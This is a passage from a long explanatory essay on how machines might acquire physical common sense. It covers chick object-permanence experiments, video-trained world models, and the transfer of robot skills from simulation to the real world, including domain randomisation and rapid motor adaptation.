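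That is a good reply to the complaint that recordings lack actions, at least for simple tasks. Ordinary video also shows people doing many things, and the first Genie model showed that a network can recover something like button presses from video alone. But moving a cup across a table is much easier than buttering bread, and video does not show how hard the knife presses.

### The world as its own best model

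Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who later co-founded iRobot, made the most radical case for acting. Robots in the 1980s typically built a detailed internal model of the room, planned a route through it and then moved. If somebody moved a chair in the meantime, the plan was wrong. In his 1990 essay "Elephants Don't Play Chess", Brooks argued that the world is its own best model because it is always up to date and has every detail, so a robot only needs to sense the right things often enough. His six-legged robot Genghis climbed over rough ground without a map, because each leg reacted to what it met.

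Brooks's principle works well for things a robot can sense at that moment, but badly for things it can't, such as a ball behind the sofa. Much of common sense concerns things that are out of sight or have not happened yet, so the principle can replace only part of it.

His more recent argument is about touch. In a September 2025 essay, "Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity", he criticises companies that expect humanoid robots to learn to use their hands from videos of people. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and video records none of what they detect. He describes an experiment by the physiologist Roland Johansson in which a person takes a match from a box and lights it. This normally takes about seven seconds, but it took roughly four times as long with numb fingertips, even though the person could still see and had decades of practice.

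Brooks adds that machine learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers had spent decades developing ways to record them, and no such tradition exists for touch. He has founded competing robot companies, so he is not neutral, but the match experiment supports his argument. The same objection applies to simulators, since programmers cannot easily write accurate rules for sensations that nobody has recorded properly.

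### Learning from one's own experience

Sutton warned in "The Bitter Lesson" against building human knowledge into machines, and he thinks that learning from human recordings repeats the mistake. In April 2025, he and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, argued in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" that imitating people cannot take a machine far beyond what people know. They think an agent should instead learn from one long stream of experience, acting in its surroundings and getting its rewards from measurable results there. A health assistant, for example, could learn from changes in a user's resting heart rate over months, rather than from whether a rater liked its advice, as a chatbot does.

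Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for proving theorems. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people, then generated some 100 million more and learned from which ones worked. They accept that earlier agents, which mastered games in simulation, did not go on to solve open-ended real-world problems, and they hope that rewards from real events will change this. AlphaProof's results are impressive, but they cannot show whether such rewards will work, because a proof checker is a perfect simulator for mathematics.

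Sutton objects to simulators because the world is always far bigger than the agent. It contains too many things, and too many other agents, for any training period to cover them all. A robot in a particular house has to learn where that family keeps its cups, and keep learning when they reorganise the kitchen. On this view, the important thing is an algorithm that never stops learning, and neither a simulator nor a fixed set of recordings provides one.

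Patel put Sutton's case to Karpathy by pointing out that animals make sense of the world without labels or language. Karpathy answered that animals don't start from scratch, since evolution built much of their machinery. He would be delighted if a single algorithm could learn everything from raw experience, but he doubts that one exists. He also thinks people use reinforcement learning mainly for motor skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop, and hardly at all for thinking. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, disagrees, mostly because he finds that he predicts people better if he assumes they do use it for thinking. Neither offers much evidence. Sutton's proposal requires agents to be able to collect enough experience, whichever of them is right about how people think.

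### What real experience costs

Real-world trials are slow. In 2016 Google researchers reported that a group of up to 14 robot arms had made about 800,000 attempts to pick things up over two months. OpenAI's agents took 380 million games to reach box surfing. At the robot arms' rate, 380 million grasps would take about 80 years. More robots would help, but each one needs space, repairs and somebody to put the objects back.

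Real trials are also dangerous, especially at the start, when the policy is close to random. A humanoid twice as tall as another with the same proportions weighs eight times as much, and Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-sized walking one. Some lessons, such as what happens when a pan of oil catches fire, are too dangerous to learn by trial.

The best answer to the complaint that real-world learning is slow is to learn more from each trial. In 2022 Philipp Wu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, put a four-legged robot on its back with no previous training and no ready-made simulator. Within an hour it had learned to roll over, stand up and walk. When the researchers then started pushing it, it learned within ten minutes to resist the pushes or get back on its feet. It learned this quickly because it built a world model from its own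 recent movements and did most of its practice inside that model's predictions. The model was itself a simulator, but the robot had learned it from its own body on a real floor.

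## Whether common sense has to be inherited

The infants in the drawbridge experiment were old enough that they could have learned their expectations from experience. A more direct test of whether common sense is inherited is to raise a newborn animal without showing it anything that could teach it a particular piece of common sense, then check whether it has it anyway. Researchers call this *controlled rearing*. It works well with chicks, which can walk on the day they hatch and can grow up without a parent.

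Chicks also *imprint*, meaning they become attached to the first moving thing they see, normally their mother, and try to rejoin it when separated. A chick that has only ever seen a shape on a computer monitor will follow that shape, so an experimenter can hide it and see where the chick looks for it.

### Chicks that had never seen anything hidden

Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, used imprinting to study *object permanence*, the expectation that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. Justin Wood studies newborn vision at Indiana University, and Elizabeth Spelke is one of his co-authors. The eggs hatched in the dark, and researchers wearing night-vision goggles carried each chick to its own white plastic chamber with a monitor on each of two opposite walls. They fed the chicks grain because a heap of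 grain has no fixed shape and so does not behave like an object.

The first experiment had eight chicks. For four days, each chick saw a single red object moving around an empty virtual room, and nothing ever passed in front of it. The tests began on the fifth day:

1. The object appears on the far side of the chamber. When the chick walks over to it, the test starts.
2. Two screens rise from the virtual floor, one on each side of the object.
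3. In some tests the object moves behind one of the screens. In others, a screen slides over to the object, covers it and slides back with the object behind it.
4. The object stays hidden for two minutes while a camera records which screen the chick stays near.

All eight chicks spent more of the first minute near the correct screen when the object had moved, and seven of the eight did when the screen had moved. The second version is harder because the chick last saw the object in the middle of the room and has to work out that it left with the screen. Over the full two minutes, the average preference for the correct screen was 2.31 standard deviations above chance in the first version and 1.45 in the second. Psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect. The preference faded during the second minute, perhaps because the chicks forgot or gave up.

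### A world where hidden objects change places

The second experiment tested whether experience could teach chicks the opposite. Eight new chicks grew up in two virtual worlds, four in each. In both worlds, an object repeatedly moved behind one of two screens, and up to 20 seconds later the screens sank into the floor. In the natural world, the object was still where it had gone. In the unnatural world, it was always where the other screen had been. The two worlds were equally predictable, so a learner with no expectations about objects could have learned either rule. Each chick saw thousands of these events, and the chicks in the unnatural world never saw a hidden object stay in place.

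In the tests, the screens stayed up. All four chicks from the unnatural world spent more of the first minute by the screen the object had gone behind, as did all four from the natural world. Over two minutes, the average preference for that screen was 2.00 standard deviations above chance for the unnatural world and 2.29 for the natural one. A chick from the unnatural world that had learned from experience would have waited by the opposite screen. Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence is an inductive bias. It lets chicks go beyond the evidence, as in the first experiment, and prevents them from learning a rule that contradicts object permanence.

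With only four chicks per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate weakening of the preference in the unnatural world, although about 1,700 tests per chick leave little doubt about what these eight chicks preferred. The chicks may also have simply gone to where they last saw their companion, which would always lead them to the natural screen, whether or not they expected to find it there. The sliding screens in the first experiment count against this explanation, but the second experiment did not use them. Even so, these chicks had thousands of chances to learn where the object would turn up, and something kept them from using what they saw.

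Some experiences do change object permanence. In earlier work, chicks raised with an object that moved along visibly broken paths developed impaired object permanence, so it matters whether the violation happens in plain view or behind a screen. Wood and colleagues also say that chicks need to see objects move slowly and smoothly to develop object permanence at all. This complicates their conclusion that it develops before hatching, since the chicks in both experiments had watched smooth movement for four days before their first test. They may have hatched with a strong tendency to assume that objects move the same way out of sight as they do in view, which is slightly less than a full concept of permanent objects.

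Experience matters for recognising objects too. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* describes three experiments in which chicks recognised objects that had surfaces but did not recognise line drawings of the same objects.

The difference between hidden and visible violations could be useful to engineers. Learned simulators such as Genie sometimes lose an object while it is out of view. An agent that kept its expectations as firmly as these chicks did could be trained in such a simulator and still expect objects to stay where it left them. But it might lose that expectation if objects also jumped around in plain view.

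### Lessons before hatching

Wood and colleagues suggest that chicks start learning about objects inside the egg. Before an animal's eyes open, waves of electrical activity cross its retina without any light. Each wave is a compact patch that holds together and travels along an unbroken path, as a moving object does, so the rest of the visual system receives signals a bit like those it would get from seeing one.

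To learn from the film, the brain needs a suitable learning rule. In *spike-timing-dependent plasticity*, the timing of two neurons' firing determines how much the connection between them strengthens. A wave makes neighbouring points of the retina fire one after another, so the brain learns to link things that follow each other closely in time. In computer simulations, networks that combined such waves with this rule gained a head start on visual tasks. Brains also have *critical periods*, after which some structures change very little. Wood and colleagues speculate that a critical period fixes the early lesson, which would explain why the unnatural world could not undo it.

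If this is right, object permanence is learned, because the brain's connections change in response to activity, but it is also innate, because chicks learn it without input from the outside world and every healthy chick learns much the same thing. The genome only has to specify how to make the waves and how to adjust the connections, which would be little enough information to fit easily through Zador's genomic bottleneck.

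The chick experiments don't test this explanation, because the researchers did not alter the waves. Retinal waves could teach the brain that things move continuously, but it is less clear how they could teach that things still exist when hidden, since a wave never goes behind anything.

Wood and colleagues propose giving machines a "prenatal" stage as well. A network would first train on artificial retinal waves, and some of what it learned would become hard to change before it started learning about the world. The training data would come from a very simple simulator, with no kitchens or furniture to program.

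### Machines in the chicks' chambers

Comparisons between animals and machines are usually unfair because the two have had different experiences. Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to fix this in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* by building copies of the chicks' chambers in a video game engine and raising simulated animals there. The test adapts Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people could tell it from a person in conversation, but requires the machine to behave like a newborn chick instead.

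The test comes from an experiment that Justin Wood published in 2013. For a week, each chick saw one object rocking back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, that object appeared on one wall, usually from a new angle, while an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour appeared on the other wall at the angle the chick was used to. The unfamiliar object was therefore usually the closer match, pixel by pixel, to what the chick had seen before. To choose correctly, the chick had to recognise the familiar object even when it looked different.

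Pak and colleagues put 312 machines through the same programme. Each had a camera and could move forwards or backwards, turn or stay still. Their networks started from random settings and went through a million steps of reinforcement learning, which rewarded them only for seeing something new or hard to predict. The researchers then stopped the learning, as happens in chicks when the critical period ends, and ran the tests.

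| | Chicks | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of time near the familiar object when the other wall was blank | 88% | 59% |
| Individuals that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Individuals that recognised the object from new angles | 87% | 5% |

Another 21% of the machines tended to prefer the unfamiliar object, which looked more like what they had seen. The machines also varied much more than the chicks, even when the machines had the same learning method and chamber.

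The machines may have done badly partly because they were rewarded for finding novelty, whereas an imprinted chick seeks out what it knows. Their networks were also small, with only two layers for processing images. But *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, a 2024 paper from the same laboratory, reported that a variety of machine "brains" also did poorly. All the chicks learned to recognise an object against new backgrounds, but none of the machines did.

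### What one object can teach

The machines did much better when they only had to learn to see. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, 2023) describes transformers trained on pictures that a camera collected as it moved through the virtual chambers. These networks learned to recognise the object from new angles, as the chicks had. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger set of experiments, with up to 80,000 pictures for each network. The paper's rough estimate is that this equals four hours of a chick's life, assuming the chick sees ten pictures a second and sleeps half the time.

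One group of networks learned to represent pictures from the same 300 milliseconds or so similarly, and pictures from other moments differently. This works because an animal usually sees the same object from one moment to the next, only from a slightly different angle. A four-layer network of this kind scored 52.5% before training, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 77.2% afterwards. Transformers, which have much less built-in knowledge of images than convolutional networks, did slightly worse but still matched or beat the chicks. Most of these networks also did well and badly on the same angles as the chicks.

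Pandey and colleagues also compared the effects of built-in structure and learning. Extra layers give a convolutional network more built-in knowledge of images. Without any training, a 10-layer network scored 60.1% and a 34-layer one 76.1%. Training on four hours of pictures with their best method then added 28.8 percentage points to the smaller network's score and only 4.2 to the larger one's, so the smaller network finished ahead. For this task, training the smaller network improved its score more than adding layers did.

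These results changed the laboratory's view. In 2013 Wood concluded from the chicks' quick success that newborn brains come with machinery for recognising objects from any angle. Pandey and colleagues, including Wood, now think a general ability to learn from how things change over time is enough.

However, the networks had an easier test than the chicks. They did not choose what to look at or walk towards anything. In the main test, the researchers attached a simple classifier and trained it on labelled pictures of both objects from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles, whereas a chick knew only one object from one range. With labels from a single range, the networks still beat chance, but by less. In a third version, without labels, most of the networks that had learned from time still told the objects apart. So the chamber provided the information needed to recognise the object, but these networks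 lacked what was needed to act on it as a chick does.

In *Solving the origins of knowledge*, Justin Wood argues that brains develop by reducing their prediction errors, and that "blank slate" networks raised in the right environments develop object recognition, imprinting and even the tendency of fish to swim in groups. But a network built to treat neighbouring moments as views of the same thing is not quite a blank slate. Wood also does not mention object permanence, the ability for which his own experiments on chicks provided the best evidence of a fixed starting point. None of these experiments put machines in the world where hidden objects change places.

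### Video from children's heads

Researchers can't control everything a child sees, but they can record some of it with a head-mounted camera, then train a network on the recordings to see whether it can learn common sense from them. SAYCam, one such collection, has 472 hours of video from three children, who each wore a camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. At ten waking hours a day, the whole collection covers about seven weeks.

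Su and colleagues chose SAYCam because a network might learn physics better from it than from internet video, even though SAYCam is much smaller. Their V-JEPA network scored 50% on IntPhys 2, the same as guessing. Other networks scored only slightly higher. V-JEPA 2, which trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52%. A smaller V-JEPA that trained on 128 hours of instructional videos scored 54%, and a network that learned from SAYCam by predicting pixels scored 53%.

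This failure is weak evidence that children need inherited knowledge. Since a network fails the test even after 1.7 million hours of video, the test cannot show whether 472 hours of the right kind would have taught it anything. Su and colleagues also found that the networks' surprise rose and fell in much the same way for the possible and impossible versions of an event, so small random differences could decide which version counted as more surprising. They point out that SAYCam covers only a small part of what a child sees and leaves out what the child does and feels. They suggest adding records of movement, since children may learn physics by comparing how they move with what they see.

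### The Zero-shot World Model

A different way of learning from similar video gave much better results. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, used BabyView, a newer collection with 868 hours from 34 children. They also trained a version of their model on 132 hours from a single child. Training works like this:

1. The program takes two frames of video, between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart, and divides each into 1,024 small patches.
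2. The network receives the whole first frame but only about 100 patches of the second.
3. It predicts the rest of the second frame, and the training algorithm adjusts it to reduce the error.

If *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the two frames and *m* is the set of patches it receives from the second, the error is

‖*f*₂ − Ψ(*f*₁, *m*)‖²,

where Ψ is the network. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the network needs the few patches from the second mainly to work out what has moved. It therefore learns to keep appearance and movement apart. When the researchers hid patches equally in both frames, the results were much worse.

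The trained network can then answer questions "zero-shot", which here means without any labelled examples. A program changes the input slightly and checks how the network's prediction changes. To find out which pixels belong to a cup, for example, the program simulates moving one patch of the cup a little to the right. The network predicts that the rest of the cup will move too and the table will stay still, so the program counts everything that moves as one object. To judge depth, the program compares the views from two side-by-side cameras and measures how far each point shifts, since near things shift more than distant ones.

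The version trained on BabyView identified which of two points was further away with over 90% accuracy. It tracked movement and picked out objects nearly as well as several systems trained on labelled examples. The single-child version did about as well on most tasks, even when it was trained on each clip only once, roughly in order of the child's age.

Aw and colleagues also tested short-term physics. A hand moves one or two objects, and the network has to predict, for example, that an object moves when pushed, or what happens to an object when the one under it moves away. The BabyView version scored close to 100% in almost every category. V-JEPA 2 did too after its usual training on internet video, but not after training on BabyView. With a child's amount of data, then, the learning method made a large difference.

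The test is fairly easy, however. The network is given the hand's final position, and its prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than the starting picture is. The test also leaves out object permanence, because the network works with two frames less than half a second apart and has no memory of anything earlier. The results therefore do not conflict with those of Su and colleagues.

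| | Su and colleagues | Aw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training video | 472 hours from three children | 868 hours from 34 children, or 132 hours from one |
| Physics test | Something hides an object, and the network has to notice an impossible outcome | A hand moves one or two objects in view |
| Needs memory of hidden objects | Yes | No |
| Result | 50%, the same as guessing | Close to 100% in almost every category |

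Aw and colleagues name object permanence as one of the next things to work on. Their network also makes blurry predictions when more than one outcome is possible, and the blur gets worse the further ahead it predicts.

### What has to be supplied

Aw and colleagues call their position "architectural nativism". On this view, a child inherits a network, a way of learning, and small programs for getting answers out of the network, and learns everything else. They see their results as evidence against the view that children inherit a lot of knowledge about objects. But some of that knowledge is in the small programs. The one that finds objects treats whatever moves together as one thing, which is close to the first of Spelke's principles, that an object moves as a connected whole. Researchers wrote that rule into the program, so the network did not have to discover it. The disagreement with Spelke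 is therefore smaller than it looks, although such a rule is much shorter than a description of what objects do.

A machine does not seem to need inherited facts to recognise objects, judge depth or predict what a push will do. It needs a suitable way of learning, such as treating images seen close together in time as views of the same thing, and a few hours or weeks of ordinary visual experience. The poor results of the simulated chicks show that a machine also needs suitable motives if it has to act on what it sees.

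Object permanence is harder to decide. The chicks' stubbornness is good evidence that animals start with something that leads to it, but that doesn't prove a machine must. V-JEPA learned a short-lived version from ordinary video, so experience can at least partly replace inheritance. The main obstacle is again the learning machinery's lack of memory. A network that processes only two frames at a time cannot learn that a ball is still behind the sofa after a minute, and neither more video nor more built-in facts would change that.

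Early data may be the easiest thing to add. PLATO needed a simulator to mark out every object in its training videos, whereas retinal waves need no labels. Pandey and colleagues list training on simulated waves as future work. A strong test would be to give this prenatal training to a network with a long enough memory, then raise it in the world where hidden objects change places. If, after thousands of contrary examples, it still searched where the object had gone, and an identical network without the waves did not, then a few simple patterns of activity could fill the role that Spelke assigns to core knowledge of objects.

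## Whether physical skills learned in simulation work in the real world

Unlike the simulated chicks, which stayed in their virtual chambers, a robot trained in simulation eventually has to work in the real world, where it usually performs worse than it did in the simulator. Engineers call this loss the *sim-to-real gap*. If the gap is large, much of what a machine has learned about how objects behave may be true only in the simulator, as would have been the case for OpenAI's box-surfing agents.

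Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, define the gap in terms of a policy's *expected return*, the total reward it earns on average. If *S* is the policy's expected return in the simulator and *R* its expected return in the real world, the gap is

|*S* − *R*|.

Suppose a robot earns one point for each cup it puts away unbroken. If it succeeds with 90% of cups in the simulator and 60% in a real kitchen, the gap between simulated and real performance is 0.3 points per cup. A small gap doesn't make a policy good, since a robot that never moves scores zero in both places. Engineers cannot remove every difference between the simulator and the world, but a policy can still work in both if it is robust to those differences.

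### Where simulators go wrong

The simplest errors are incorrect physical values. A simulator needs a value for every mass, the friction in every joint and the grip of every surface. Many of these are hard to measure, and they change as parts wear or warm up. Aljalbout and colleagues also mention batteries, which simulators rarely include. A motor's torque depends on the voltage it receives, so a robot with a low battery is weaker than the simulated version.

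Other errors come from what the simulator leaves out. Most simulators treat objects and the robot's limbs as perfectly rigid, though real ones bend and vibrate. Contact is especially difficult to simulate. When a fingertip presses on a sponge, both change shape, and the grip can switch between sticking and slipping. To run fast, simulators usually approximate this with a few points of contact or stiff springs. Cloth and liquids take much more computation, and touch is harder still because, as Brooks says, hardly anybody has recorded it properly.

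A simulator also advances time in steps. If each step lasts a hundredth of a second, a ball travelling at 5 metres a second jumps 5 centimetres at a time, so it can end up inside a wooden board before the program detects a collision. The program then has to push the two apart, and it may push so hard that the ball shoots off.

Simulation also differs from the real world in perception and timing. Rendered pictures are usually cleaner than real ones, and a simulator can supply the exact outline of every object. *Fail2Progress*, a 2025 robotics paper, points out that a real robot has to find objects in clutter and from partial views. There is also a delay between the camera and the motors. If an arm moves at half a metre a second and the delay is 50 milliseconds, the hand is 2.5 centimetres past where the latest picture shows it.

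*Physical AI* (2026) adds two less obvious causes of failure. Training may not have included the objects and tasks that the robot encounters, and the simulator may count something as a success that would fail in reality, such as a part that goes in to the right depth but would not stay there. Simulated people also usually follow fixed patterns, so a policy might learn to rely on them to step aside.

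Small errors can grow over the course of a task. Suppose a policy that learned by copying demonstrations makes a mistake once in a thousand steps, or 0.1 times per 100-step task on average. A mistake may take the robot into a situation that the demonstrations never covered. In the worst case, it then fails at every remaining step, which is about 50 steps on average. This gives an average of 5 failed steps per task, and that number rises with the square of the task's length.

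Reinforcement learning makes all of these problems worse, because it strengthens whatever earns reward, including tricks that depend on the simulator's errors.

### Fitting the simulator to the robot

The most obvious remedy is to correct the numbers, which engineers call *system identification*:

1. They make the real robot carry out a series of movements, and record the commands and what happened.
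2. They run the same commands in the simulator.
3. A program adjusts the simulator's masses, friction and other values until the simulated movements match the recorded ones.
4. They check the result on movements that they did not use for the fitting.

If a part of the robot is too complicated to model with equations, researchers can train a neural network to imitate it. In 2019 a team at ETH Zurich recorded the motors of a four-legged robot for a few minutes, trained a small network on the recordings, and used it to simulate the motors.

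However, errors in the fitted values can cancel out. A simulated arm that is too heavy but has too little friction may match the recordings, then move inaccurately when it picks something up. Fitting also cannot add physical effects that the simulator lacks, and it must be repeated when the robot or its surroundings change.

### Training in many simulators at once

*Domain randomisation* accepts that the simulator will be wrong, and trains the policy in many versions that are wrong in different ways. At the start of each attempt, the program picks new values for friction, mass, lighting and so on, and the policy has to cope with them. *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (2019) gives the objective as

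θ* = argmax E[*J*ₘ(π)], with *m* drawn from *p*.

Here θ is the settings of the policy's network, *m* is one version of the simulator, *p* is the range of versions and how often each comes up, and *J*ₘ(π) is the expected return of policy π in version *m*. Training looks for the settings with the highest average return across the versions. If the versions vary enough, the real world resembles just another version.

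Imagine a robot that lifts a cup between two fingers and should squeeze no harder than it has to. The cup weighs 3 newtons (about 300 grams). If μ is the friction coefficient between finger and cup, each finger has to press with at least

3 / (2μ) newtons.

In a simulator where the cup's coefficient of friction, μ, is always 0.5, the policy learns to press with 3 newtons. If the real cup has a μ of 0.4, it needs 3.75 newtons, and the robot drops it. If μ instead varies between 0.3 and 0.8 during training, and training penalizes dropping a cup far more than squeezing it too hard, a policy that always uses the same grip will learn to press with 5 newtons. That is enough for the whole range, so the robot can lift the real cup. A greasy cup with a μ of 0.2, which is outside the range, needs 7.5 newtons and slips.

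Engineers could extend the range down to 0.1, but then the robot would have to press with 15 newtons every time and might crush a paper cup. Widening the range too far makes a policy clumsy or overcautious, though a range that is too narrow may not include real-world conditions.

A policy with memory can avoid some of this trade-off by starting gently and pressing harder when it detects that the cup is slipping. If it has learned to keep pressing harder until the slipping stops, it can also lift the greasy cup. If it has learned to stop at 5 newtons, because no cup in training needed more, it will drop the greasy cup. The two policies behave identically in training, so we cannot tell from their simulator scores which one the robot has.

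### When randomisation is enough

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, work out when randomisation succeeds without any training in the real world. They treat the simulator as a set of possible worlds that includes the real one, though nobody knows which it is. They assume that training finds the policy that does best on average across the set, then examine the gap between the reward it gets in the real world and the reward the best possible policy would get there. This gap is large for a robot that never moves.

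If a task has *H* steps and each is worth at most one point, no policy can lose more than *H* points. The table shows how the loss grows with *H*, leaving out constants and some smaller factors.

| Possible worlds | Loss |
|---|---|
| A limited number, all clearly different | At most about (log *H*)³ |
| A limited number, some perhaps nearly alike | At most about √*H* |
| Infinitely many that vary smoothly | At most about √*H* |
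| Worlds where the robot can get stuck for good | Can be proportional to *H* |

In the first three cases, the average loss per step shrinks as the task gets longer. For 10,000 steps, √*H* is 100, or 1% of the maximum. The policy can use its early steps to identify which world it is in and then act accordingly, so Chen and colleagues stress that it needs memory.

A robot that breaks its leg on its first step cannot use what it learned from that step. Chen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the robot can always get from any situation to any other in a limited time. That assumption is reasonable for an arm moving over an empty table, but not for one that handles eggs, because the arm cannot undo breaking an egg.

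The theory also assumes that the real world is one of the simulated ones, which is a stronger assumption. Changing the friction values in a simulator that doesn't model cloth will not add cloth to it. The theory therefore gives good reason to use randomisation when a simulator's parameter values may be wrong, but little guidance when the simulator leaves out a phenomenon. Its constants could also be large in practice, so it does not predict how well any particular robot will do.

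### Working out the conditions while walking

A policy with memory has to discover for itself how to identify its surroundings. In 2021 Ashish Kumar and colleagues published a method called *rapid motor adaptation* (RMA), which teaches this directly:

1. A simulator varies the friction, the load on a four-legged robot, the strength of its motors and the terrain. One network compresses these values into eight numbers. The walking policy receives the eight numbers along with the robot's joint angles and other readings, and learns by reinforcement learning.
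2. A second network learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half-second of the robot's movements and commands. The simulator provides the right answers.
3. On the real robot nobody knows the friction, so the policy uses the second network's estimate, which is updated several times a second.

For example, if a foot slides further than the command should have moved it, the ground is probably slippery. The second network updates its estimate, and the policy changes the robot's gait in response. The policy isn't retrained, so the robot can adjust to ice without first learning from repeated falls.

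RMA has the same basic limit as randomisation because the eight numbers describe only what varied in training. However, it can sometimes treat a new situation as a mixture of familiar ones. For example, deep mud might resemble a heavy load combined with rough ground, and the same response may work for both.

### Adding real data

Engineers can also train a policy on simulated and real examples together, using the simulated ones to add variety and the real ones to correct the simulator's errors. If they have 5,000 simulated demonstrations and 50 real ones and pick examples at random, only about one in a hundred is real, and the policy learns mostly from the simulator. So they usually fix the share of real examples, at a fifth for instance, and reuse each real demonstration many times.

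Abhiram Maddukuri and colleagues reported in 2025 that adding simulated data to real training data improved robot arms' performance on real tasks by 38% on average, even when the simulation differed noticeably from reality. This may well be the most practical remedy. But it means giving up the idea of training a robot entirely in simulation, and someone has to collect real data for each new kind of robot or task.

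### Hands and legs trained in simulation, 2019 to 2022

OpenAI's 2019 robot hand is a famous early success of domain randomisation. It turned the faces of a Rubik's cube after its policy had practised for the equivalent of about 13,000 years in simulation. Training began with a single version of the simulator. Whenever the policy did well at the edge of a simulator setting's range, a program widened that range, so no one had to guess the right ranges in advance.

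On a real robot hand, the best policy trained in simulation completed 60% of Rubik's Cube attempts that needed 15 face turns and 20% of those that needed 26. Each figure comes from only ten attempts. The policy still worked when the hand wore a rubber glove or was prodded with a toy giraffe, neither of which had been in the simulator. The network had learned only to handle the cube, while an ordinary algorithm worked out which faces to turn.

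Walking robots soon did better. Kumar and colleagues reported that RMA never failed in their trials on sand, mud, hiking trails, tall grass and a dirt pile. The robot got down the steps of a hiking trail in 70% of attempts and over piles of cement and pebbles in 80%, though it had trained on neither.

In a 2022 announcement, DARPA presented RMA as a result of its Machine Common Sense programme, which also ran the ball-fetching tests. It described two more robots that had trained only in simulation:

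- Cassie, a two-legged robot at Oregon State University, learned to carry loads that slosh or shift. It then walked on a real treadmill for several minutes with each of four such loads. Before this training it had fallen immediately.
- A robot with a many-fingered hand at the University of Utah picked up unfamiliar real objects more than 93% of the time, compared with 78% for existing methods.

DARPA funded and promoted this work, but the results agree with what other laboratories found. Simulation has also become much more efficient since then. Aljalbout and colleagues describe simulators that run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. They also describe drones, trained mainly in simulation, that have beaten human champions in races.

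### Why walking transfers better than handling objects

The physical properties that matter most for a walking robot are those of its own body, which change little from day to day. Engineers can measure its legs once and use the measurements everywhere. But a kitchen robot handles hundreds of objects made by other people, each with its own shape, weight, stiffness and surface.

Walking also tolerates errors better than handling objects does. If a foot lands two centimetres from where it should, the robot can usually correct on the next step, but a key two millimetres out of place won't go into the lock. A failed grasp may also knock the object over or push it out of reach, which makes the next attempt harder. In Chen and colleagues' terms, a robot walking on level ground can mostly get back to where it was, while a robot handling objects often can't.

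Legged robots can also walk without cameras. The RMA and Cassie controllers relied on measurements of the robot's own joints and movements, so differences between rendered and real images did not affect them. A robot arm needs cameras to locate the object it is reaching for. Once its fingers close, they often block the camera's view, and touch would then be the best source of information.

How well a skill learned in simulation works in the real world depends on the task. Small errors matter much less when picking up one solid object than when walking down a wet staircase with a tray of glasses, which may be why the Utah hand did so well.

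### A reasoning model learns to use an arm

A November 2026 experiment avoids much of the difficulty by leaving the details of movement to the robot. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen3.8-27B, a freely available model that can process images and reason in words. In each round, the model receives the arm's position and new pictures from the robot's cameras, reasons about what to do, and gives a new position for the robot's hand. Standard software works out the joint angles, and the robot's controller moves the arm.

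The model's only reward was one point for completing a task. At first it succeeded in 1.6% of attempts on LIBERO, a simulated test for robot arms. This was close to the cold start that Karpathy described, so Tang and colleagues began with tasks the model sometimes completed and added harder ones as it improved.

| Training in simulation | Success on LIBERO | Success on a real two-armed robot |
|---|---|---|
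| None | 1.6% | 0% |
| LIBERO only | 74.4% | 23% |
| LIBERO, then two tasks with a two-armed robot | not reported here | 60% |

The real-world tasks were to pick up various objects and to push three blocks into line with a set square. The model had never trained on that robot. But with only 30 trials for each version, the true rate behind the 60% could easily be anywhere from about 42% to 75%.

The LIBERO tasks were different from the real ones, so the table's columns do not measure the gap between simulation and reality. A closer comparison is with simulated versions of the two real tasks, on a different two-armed robot. In those simulations, the model trained only on LIBERO succeeded in 39.9% of attempts at picking up and 17.0% of attempts at lining up blocks. Weighted to match the mix of tasks in the real trials, its overall success rate was about 32%, compared with 23% in reality, a difference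 small enough to be due to chance.

This method transfers well partly because a position means the same thing in the simulator and in the real world. The real robot's controller handles friction and inertia, so the model needs to learn much less about them. The disadvantage is that the arm normally stops before the model makes its next decision. This works for lining up blocks, but the robot could not catch a falling cup.

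### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

Engineers also use simulators to decide which policy to put on a robot. The simulated success rates can be wrong as long as better policies get higher scores. Researchers usually report the correlation between simulated and real success rates, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Many also report the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), which measures how serious the ranking mistakes are. To calculate it, they find the largest difference in real success rate between each policy and any other that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it, then average these differences across all policies. If there are only two policies, which really succeed 60% and 50% of the time, and the simulator ranks them in the wrong order, the MMRV is 0.1.

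Correlation and MMRV can't be used to detect a consistent bias. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 20%, 40% and 60%, and the simulator predicts 50%, 60% and 70%. The correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0, both perfect scores, even though the predicted success rate for the worst policy is more than twice the real one.

Ordinary physics simulators give mixed results. *MESA* (2026) compares a simulated test with RoboArena, where people judge pairs of policies on real robots without knowing which is which. The rankings were broadly the same, except that two methods in the middle changed places. But the policies in the simulator had been fine-tuned on simulated data. Policies trained on real data succeeded there too rarely to be ranked, so skills can also fail to transfer from the real world to simulation. Engineers can use such a test to help choose a training method, but not to determine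 whether a particular robot is ready.

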